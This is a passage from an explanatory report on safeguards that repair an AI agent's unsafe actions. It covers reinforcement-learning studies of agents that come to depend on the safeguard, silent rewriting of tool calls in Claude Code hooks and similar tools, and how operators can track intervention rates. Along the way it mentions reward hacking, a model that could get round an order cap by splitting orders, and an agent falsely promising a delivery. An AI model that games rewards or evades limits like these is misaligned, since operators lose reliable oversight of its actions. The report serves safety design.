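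Without a penalty, recording the original action worked much worse with projection than with replacement. This may be because projection substitutes a safe action close to the proposed one, so the agent has less to gain from correcting its mistake. With random replacement, an invalid proposal earns only what a random safe action would, which is usually less than the agent could get from a good valid proposal. Krasowski and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

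Recording the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, particularly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement usually changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the agent would have chosen. They recommend using a penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

A constant penalty for every repair was enough to improve performance in these tests, but it penalizes a plan that is $4,000 over the cap as much as one that is $8,000 over. Markgraf and colleagues cite later work, including experiments with real drones, in which penalties proportional to the size of the repair often worked better.

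The benchmark doesn't show that replacement is generally better for training, because both tasks involved balancing, where staying safe and doing well usually require similar actions. In a shop, a random safe action may hurt performance much more. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty may encourage reward hacking, where the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

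### Testing the agent with the safeguard off

An agent can do well in training because the repair module corrects its mistakes, then fail when the module is absent. To test for this dependence, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. One task was to balance a pendulum. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, one in two dimensions and one in three, without exceeding a speed limit that tightened as it approached. After training, they tested each agent 100 times with the repair module on and 100 times with it off. They considered an agent dependent if its reward and success rate dropped significantly without the module.

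Each of the four safeguards tested combined an explicit or implicit safety check with either projection or replacement by a backup controller. The table gives the docking success rates for agents trained with PPO. In each cell, the first figure is with the safeguard on and the second is with it off.

| Safeguard used in training | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
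| Explicit, replacement | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% |
| Explicit, projection | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% |
| Implicit, replacement | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% |
| Implicit, projection | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

Agents trained in two dimensions with projection and no penalty had the largest drops. They had the highest success rates in that task with the safeguard on, so testing only with it on would have made them look like the best agents.

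Hamilton and colleagues suggest that replacement leaves the agent freer to explore because the backup controller intervenes only at the last moment. Projection makes smaller but more frequent corrections. With explicit projection and no penalty, the safeguard changed about 288 of the 327 actions in an average 2D run.

Penalties reduced dependence in most of these cases but didn't always eliminate it, possibly because the penalty was only 0.001 points per intervention. With explicit projection, agents trained with the penalty still needed about 199 interventions per 2D run. That made the total penalty about 0.2 points, while a successful docking earned 1 point. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

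PPO agents did worst when training recorded the executed action. These agents docked in at most 3% of tests with the safeguard on, and never with it off. On the pendulum task, their average reward fell from 851 to 307 when the safeguard was off, and they then stayed within the permitted angle for an average of only 65 of the 200 steps. The other PPO agents scored about 988 with or without the safeguard. These results support Krasowski and colleagues' advice against recording executed actions with on-policy algorithms.

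The docking success rates also don't capture some unsafe behaviour. Agents trained with explicit replacement and no penalty docked in 83% of 2D tests with the safeguard off, almost the same as with it on. But without the safeguard, they broke the speed rules about 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. Agents trained with the same safeguard and a penalty broke them about once per run. A test for dependence on the safeguard therefore has to count violations as well as successes.

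Chance may explain some of the differences between safeguards. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of agents without any safeguard but with penalties for breaking the rules. The groups should have performed similarly, but their 2D success rates ranged from 68% to 93%. The drops when the safeguard was switched off are more reliable, because they come from testing the same agents with and without it.

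Overall, Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising violations without a safeguard was the most effective way to train. This is practical in a simulator, where violations do no damage. When training has to be safe, they recommend a safeguard with a penalty for each intervention.

The researchers also concluded that on-policy agents benefited more from the safeguard and were more likely to depend on it. However, agents trained with SAC, the off-policy algorithm, rarely docked under any set-up. The experiment used reward values designed for PPO, which may explain SAC's poor results and makes this a weak comparison of the two types of algorithm.

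### When is dependence a fault?

Some systems are designed to rely on a safeguard. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to keep machines balanced with as few control updates as possible. At each update, the agent chooses a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication but may let the machine become unstable. The agent must perform as well as possible within the limits that the safeguard enforces.

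Before each command, the safeguard predicts how far the machine will tilt. If the tilt would be too large, the safeguard substitutes a command from a backup controller and sets the shortest permitted wait. The agent then loses 100 points, and its next observation includes a signal that the safeguard intervened. The agent therefore has the information and the incentive to avoid further repairs.

The table shows the average wait between updates. The conventional method uses a mathematical model to calculate how long it can safely wait.

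| Task | Conventional method | Agent trained with safeguard | Share of decisions changed | Agent trained without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.385 s | 0.37% | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a moving cart | 0.212 s | 0.308 s | 0.04% | 0.167 s |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0.080 s | 0.281 s | 1.96% | 0.222 s |

The agents trained with the safeguard waited longer than the others but rarely needed a repair. These results come from the best version saved during training, and some final versions needed far more repairs. The comparison in the last column removed the penalty as well as the safeguard, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repair. It appears to use agents trained from scratch without the safeguard, so it measures how much the safeguard helped training. Hamilton and colleagues instead tested whether an agent trained with the safeguard can manage without it.

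In another experiment, Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum agent's wait at 0.40 seconds and let it choose only the command. The safeguard then changed 80.6% of the agent's decisions, and the average wait fell to 0.118 seconds. Relying this heavily on the backup controller is a fault even though the pendulum stayed upright, because the learned agent added little to a controller that engineers had already designed. Chimera had a similar problem when its repair module repeatedly set the minimum price.

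Relying on the safeguard is more reasonable when an agent needs it only in unexpected conditions, which is its intended use. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart and pole 30% lighter than in training, the safeguard changed 13.9% of decisions and the average wait fell by 37%, but the system remained stable.

The safeguard also has to be reliable in those conditions. For a more complex three-dimensional drone, the backup controller's mathematical guarantee didn't hold at the update rate the researchers chose. The trained agent never triggered the safeguard in the reported tests, even when the drone was 30% heavier or lighter. If the agent had needed frequent repairs, it would have relied on a backup controller with no proof of safety.

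Dependence on the safeguard is therefore acceptable if the safeguard will always be running and its guarantee covers the conditions the agent will face. It is a serious fault if another team might deploy the agent without the safeguard, or if the safeguard's model of the world might be wrong. Testing the agent with the safeguard off, in a simulator if necessary, shows how much the agent depends on it.

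It is still unclear which algorithms learn best alongside a safeguard. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO reached an average wait of only about 0.09 seconds, while the off-policy algorithms reached 0.38 seconds or more. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy algorithms learn more easily from rare, large penalties because they store and reuse past experience. Hamilton and colleagues got the opposite result, but the two studies used very different tasks and penalties.

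### Would language models learn the same lessons?

None of these experiments trained a language model on repaired outputs, so it is uncertain whether their findings apply to language-model agents. GPT-4o received feedback in Akarlar's pricing experiment but wasn't trained on it, so a new run would start without that feedback.

Repair could lead to the wrong action getting credit if a company later trained the model on its activity logs. Suppose a refund tool requires a closing bracket that the model often omits, and middleware adds it. If the log stores the original call and marks it as successful, training on the log would reinforce the omission. If the log stores the repaired call instead, training would teach the correct format.

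Repairs to values are harder to learn from. If the module cuts a $500 refund to the $200 the customer paid, the repaired call shows the right amount but not the reason. The model might learn to request $200 in similar cases, even when the customer paid a different amount. A penalty would show that the original call was wrong, but the model would still need the amount paid and the rule to work out the correct refund.

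In abductive learning, neural networks train on repaired labels. Gao and Jiang analysed a simplified model in which training could settle permanently on an interpretation that satisfied the rules but was wrong. A language model that trains on its own repaired calls might similarly learn to repeat a bad repair. If developers log the original and repaired versions of each call, along with the reason for the change, they can at least check the repairs before training on them.

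## What can go wrong when a repair is silent?

A log that keeps both versions of each call helps developers later, but some repairs also need to be reported to people and to the model while the agent is still working. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to order 500 mugs for a customer's conference and confirm the delivery. The agent tries to order 500, but a rule caps each order at 200, so the module reduces the quantity to 200. The supplier's system returns "order accepted", and the agent emails the customer that all 500 mugs will arrive on Friday.

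Rejecting the order would have done less damage, because the agent would have received an error and had no reason to promise anything.

### Who needs to know?

If a repair isn't recorded in the model's context, the model bases later decisions on the action it proposed, not the one that was carried out. For example, if a repair reduces an order for 500 mugs, the context still contains the original order, and next week the model may decide not to reorder because the shop appears to have plenty of stock. The validator is unlikely to catch such mistakes, because actions like sending an email or not placing an order are valid.

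The operator, who runs the agent and answers for its behaviour, needs to know how often the module repairs an action, because an agent whose every mistake is repaired looks the same from outside as one that makes none.

The user needs to know about the repair because the result differs from the request. The owner wanted 500 mugs and has 200. They could have found a second supplier or asked for an exception to the cap if they had heard about the cut before Friday.

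### A clean log and a failing model

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals a day, of which 2% are invalid, and the validator misses 1% of the invalid ones. The number of invalid actions that slip through each day is

proposals × invalid share × miss rate = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2

That is one every five days. Then something changes, perhaps a model update or a new prompt, and the invalid share rises to 30%.

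| Daily average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proposals | 20 | 300 |
| Invalid proposals that the module repairs | 19.8 | 297 |
| Invalid proposals that slip through | 0.2 | 3 |
| Caught violations that the system executes | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention rate | 1.98% | 29.7% |

The agent now does 15 times as much damage, but a log of caught violations still shows zero, because the module repairs every violation the validator catches and the log doesn't record the ones the validator misses. Chimera's record of zero violations has the same weakness. It was zero under both the balanced prompt and the volume prompt, even though the unaided model broke the rules far more often under the volume prompt.

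A guardrail that only blocks would let the same three actions through. But it would also stop 297 actions a day, and people would soon complain about unfinished tasks. Repair removes the warning those complaints provide, so the operator has to watch the intervention rate instead.

The intervention rate also gives early warning of smaller changes. If the invalid share rises from 2% to 3%, the module makes about 210 repairs a week instead of 140, far more than chance would normally explain. Escapes rise only from 1.4 a week to 2.1, a change nobody would notice even if they could count the escapes.

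The repair rate may be high because the model got worse, the supplier lowered its limits, or someone tightened a rule. Counting repairs separately for each rule helps distinguish these causes. But if the validator starts to miss more violations, the repair rate falls and the agent appears to improve. A model that came to depend on repair during training would be especially dangerous if the repair module stopped working and nobody noticed.

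The operator therefore also needs an independent check of some executed actions, including those the validator passed. With three escapes per 1,000 actions, a random sample of 100 a day would find only one about every three days.

### When the repair is wrong

A cut to an order that exceeds a cap at least corrects a definite violation. Silence is riskier when the system only suspects a mistake, because the repair may replace something that was right. Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this risk on arithmetic word problems. One language model had already solved each problem, and the system had to decide whether to keep that solution or replace it. Xia calls the replacement a repair, but a second language model writes it, so in this report's terms the method is regeneration followed by a symbolic test. It works as follows:

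1. Simple rule-based checks look for warning signs in the original solution, such as faulty arithmetic or a number from the problem that the solution never uses. Without a serious warning, the original stands.
2. If there is one, a stronger model writes up to three new solutions.
3. Each new solution has to pass an acceptance test. Its answer must differ from the original one and generally has to follow from an explicit calculation. The solution must also show no serious sign of misreading the problem, such as subtracting a quantity that should be added.
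4. The system uses the first new solution that passes. If none passes, it keeps the original.

The main test used the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K benchmark, 58 of which the first model had got wrong. Xia compared the full system with simpler ways of using the stronger model.

| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every original answer | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
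| Solve every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solve only the suspicious problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Three attempts and the acceptance test, without showing the original solution | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| Full system | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

Solving every problem again broke more answers than it fixed, even with a stronger model, because very few of the original answers were wrong. The acceptance test made a large difference. When Xia removed only the requirement for an explicit calculation, the system fixed 15 answers and broke two.

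The zero in the last row is partly luck. In three repeat runs on the same original solutions, the full system broke zero, one and two correct answers. On another problem set, with a much weaker first model, it fixed 92 answers and broke none in the main sample of 1,000. In three further samples, it broke two, four and six correct answers.

The checks were also poor at finding errors. Of the 508 solutions they flagged, 465 were correct. Caution also has a drawback, because the acceptance test rejected correct new solutions to eight problems that the first model had got wrong.

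Someone who reads only the final solution can't tell that the system replaced an earlier one. Xia prompts the stronger model to use the hint about the suspected error without mentioning it, and the acceptance test rejects any solution with a phrase such as "previous reasoning". These rules are meant to keep rambling self-criticism out of the answer. Xia has also released logs of the replacements, so operators can review them.

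But the reader could have used that information. Of the 20 replacements in the main run, three (15%) were still wrong, compared with only about 3% of the answers that the system left alone. In one problem about juggling, the original answer was 2, the replacement was 6 and the correct answer was 4. A note that two models had disagreed would give a student good reason to check the working. Twenty is a small number, but the repeat runs support the same conclusion. Over all four runs, 61 of 78 replacements fixed an error and 17 did not.

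### What Claude Code reports about a rewritten call

Several current agent products let developers rewrite a tool call just before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can do this with a PreToolUse hook, a program of their own that runs before a tool call. The hook can return new input for the tool that completely replaces the model's input. It can also return a decision and a reason, and Anthropic documents who receives the reason in each case.

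| Hook's decision | What happens to the call | Who receives the hook's reason |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | It doesn't run | The model |
| `ask` | The user sees the changed input and decides | The user |
| `allow` | The changed call normally runs without a prompt | Nobody, though the debug log records it |

By default, therefore, blocking informs the model, while an automatic repair informs neither the model nor the user. To tell them, a developer has to fill in two more fields, one that adds a note for the model next to the tool's result and one that shows the user a message.

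The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* covers a related feature, in which an application changes a call as the user approves it. According to the document, Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything".

A tool's result may reveal the repair. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes a hook that redirects every new file to a sandbox, a separate folder where mistakes do no harm. The tool's result names the folder where the file was saved, so the model can notice the change and tell the user where to look. The result of the mug order didn't show the change. A supplier's reply of "200 mugs ordered" would probably have prevented the false promise without any change to the repair module.

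A PostToolUse hook can also replace a tool's result before the model reads it, although the tool has already run and its effects remain. Anthropic warns that removing error details can lead Claude to proceed "on a false assumption". Another hook changes the text on the user's screen but leaves the original in the transcript and in the model's context. These features have good uses, such as hiding passwords, but when all of them are in use, what the user sees, what the model reads and what the tool did could all differ.

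Repairs can also stop quietly when a hook fails. If a PreToolUse hook crashes or times out, Claude Code normally goes ahead with the call, although a crash produces an error notice in the transcript. A mistyped file path could turn off every repair, and the intervention rate would fall to zero. Developers can set most hooks to block the call on failure instead.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a similar gap. When a person rejects a call, LangChain marks the resulting message so that an application can display it differently. According to LangChain's *human in the loop*, it doesn't mark the tool's output after an edit, so an application can't use a mark to tell an edited call from one approved unchanged. LangChain also advises people to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach, run the tool several times or do something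 unexpected.

### Agents misled by rewritten commands

Users have reported some of these problems with RTK, a tool that rewrites an agent's shell commands to return shorter output, which saves tokens. RTK uses the same kind of hook as repair does, but it isn't repair, because the original commands are usually valid. The rewriting is silent by design, and according to RTK's documentation, "Claude never knows the command was modified".

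The model can sometimes see signs of a silent repair. In *RTK rewrites confuse LLM resulting in loops* (2026), a user describes an agent checking code with a program called ruff. RTK had put its own name in front of the command. The check found no problems, but the model noticed the extra word and concluded, "I keep accidentally typing 'rtk' instead of 'ruff'". It then repeatedly tried to correct a mistake it hadn't made.

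Other reports concern missing information. *Output lost on composite commands (make ci-local / vitest)* (2026) describes how RTK's filter removed the summary lines from the output of a set of software tests, so the agent couldn't see the overall result. *Auto-rewriting discovery commands can lose exact file/path semantics for agents* explains that if a rewritten file search leaves out part of a path, the agent may open the wrong file or decide that no file exists. The command still succeeds, so the agent receives what the report calls "a false observation" without an error to investigate.

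Silent repairs can also mislead operators. An RTK contributor explains in *A 12-PR sprint* that Claude Code's transcripts contain the command from before the hook changed it. RTK's usage report relied on those transcripts, so it listed savings as missed when the rewritten commands had achieved them. Anyone investigating an accident from such a transcript would see the command the agent proposed instead of the one that ran.

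These reports come from individual users and developers of one tool. They show that a rewritten call can mislead an agent, but not how often this happens or whether a repaired value, such as a smaller order, misleads agents more than a rewritten command does.

### Keeping a repair record

The cheapest remedy is to record every repair. For the mugs, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
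|---|---|
| Proposal | Order 500 mugs |
| Rule | At most 200 units per order |
| Executed action | Order for 200 mugs, confirmed by the supplier |
| Size of change | 300 units, or 60% |

The operator can use these records to calculate the intervention rate and see which rules cause the most repairs. The size of each repair matters because 20 small trims a day would give the same rate as 20 orders a day cut by more than half. Labels and recipients have no natural measure of distance between values, so the record can only show that the value changed.

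The entry for the executed action should come from the component that carried it out. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reports in *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)* that a hook changed the text of a new file, but Cursor wrote the original text. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the fault. Another user reports the same problem with the tool that hands tasks to other agents, in *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*. A record based on the hook's output would have listed repairs that never took effect.

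Records of repairs take little computing power, but they may contain customers' addresses or payment details, so they need the same protection as the original data. They also don't help the model or the user, who normally can't read them, or an operator who doesn't check them.

### Telling the model

A short note next to the tool's result would have prevented the false email: "The supplier received an order for 200 mugs. The limit is 200 per order." In Claude Code, the model reads such a note before choosing its next step. Anthropic recommends writing these notes as plain statements of fact. A note that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, and Claude may then show the text to the user instead of treating it as information.

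The note can still arrive too late, because agents sometimes issue several tool calls at once. If the model sends the order and the email together, the promise goes out before the model receives the note about the cut. To prevent this, the system would have to hold back any call that depends on the repaired one, and those calls may be hard to identify.

A model that is told the limit can also get around it by splitting the order. The owner may want this, or may have set the cap to prevent it. If the cap is meant to protect the shop's cash, it should apply to total spending rather than to each order.

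Telling the model about a repair also doesn't guarantee better proposals. Akarlar describes how Chimera returns a warning explaining the repair when it clips a price change, yet the model kept proposing deep discounts under the volume prompt. Explanations helped the legged robot's planner more, but the planner still made unsafe proposals. The stronger reason for telling the model is that it then has accurate information about what happened.

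In Claude Code's auto mode, the software reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The review covers the input that the model wrote, not a version that a hook produces afterwards. If a hook changes the input without returning a decision, Claude Code can deny the call and explain that a hook changed it after the review. The model can then propose the changed version itself. That version is reviewed too, and the software ignores any further changes from the hook. This takes an extra step, but the action that runs is one the model proposed. Many hooks that edit files or shell commands are exempt from this procedure.

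### Limits and approval

A system can also limit how much it repairs before it asks a person. Suppose the shop lets the module change a quantity by up to 10% on its own. The module would cut an order for 210 mugs to 200 without asking, but the order for 500 would have to shrink by 60%, so the module would hold it and ask the owner. A second limit can cap the number of repairs in one task, for instance at three. This catches an agent that keeps proposing 210, since ten such orders would leave the shop 100 mugs short even though each repair is within the 10% limit.

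There is little evidence to guide the choice of these numbers. Low limits also take up people's time. In the earlier example of 297 repairs a day, if a tenth exceeded the limit and each took five minutes to review, the operator would spend about two and a half hours a day on them. Limits also work only where the agent can safely wait for a review, as it can in a shop but not in a moving car.

A small change can alter the meaning of an action, as with an ambiguous date or one digit of an account number. The module should ask for approval of changes like these whatever their size, because the percentage changed is a poor guide to whether the meaning is different.

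Claude Code's `ask` decision shows the user the changed input for approval. The owner might approve an order for 200 mugs without realising that the agent had tried to order 500, so the hook's reason should also state the original amount. If nobody is there to answer the prompt, Claude Code denies the call and gives the reason to the model, so the system falls back on blocking the action and asking the model again.

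### When silence is reasonable

Some repairs are not worth mentioning. If middleware adds a missing bracket to a tool call, the request stays the same, and knowing about the repair wouldn't change what the model or the user does. A message about it would take up space in the model's context and could distract it from the task. The RTK user's agent might have done better with either no sign of the rewriting or a one-line explanation than with a change that was only partly hidden.

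People also start to ignore messages when they get too many. Xia checked 50 of the warnings about misread quantities by hand and judged 44 of them harmless. An owner who received such warnings every day would probably stop reading them before an important one arrived. This is a reason not to notify the user, and often not the model either, but the operator should still count bracket repairs, because a sudden rise in malformed calls may be the earliest sign that a model update has gone wrong.

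It is harder to decide whether a repair should be silent when someone is probing the rules. Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot for a 90% discount, and the module cuts it to 30% and reports to the model that 30% is the maximum. The model may repeat this to the customer, who will then ask for 30% every time and may tell others.

Withholding the explanation doesn't help much if the module uses projection, because the customer can infer the limit from the discount on the bill, as the thief could from the reduced payment. If the module instead rejected excessive discounts without giving a reason, the customer could find a whole-number limit between 1% and 100% in about seven attempts by halving the range each time. A fixed fallback, such as a 10% discount for anyone who asks for too much, reveals less than projection does. It is safe to give the model the 10% figure, which it needs to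 quote the right price, while the 30% limit stays in the operator's record.
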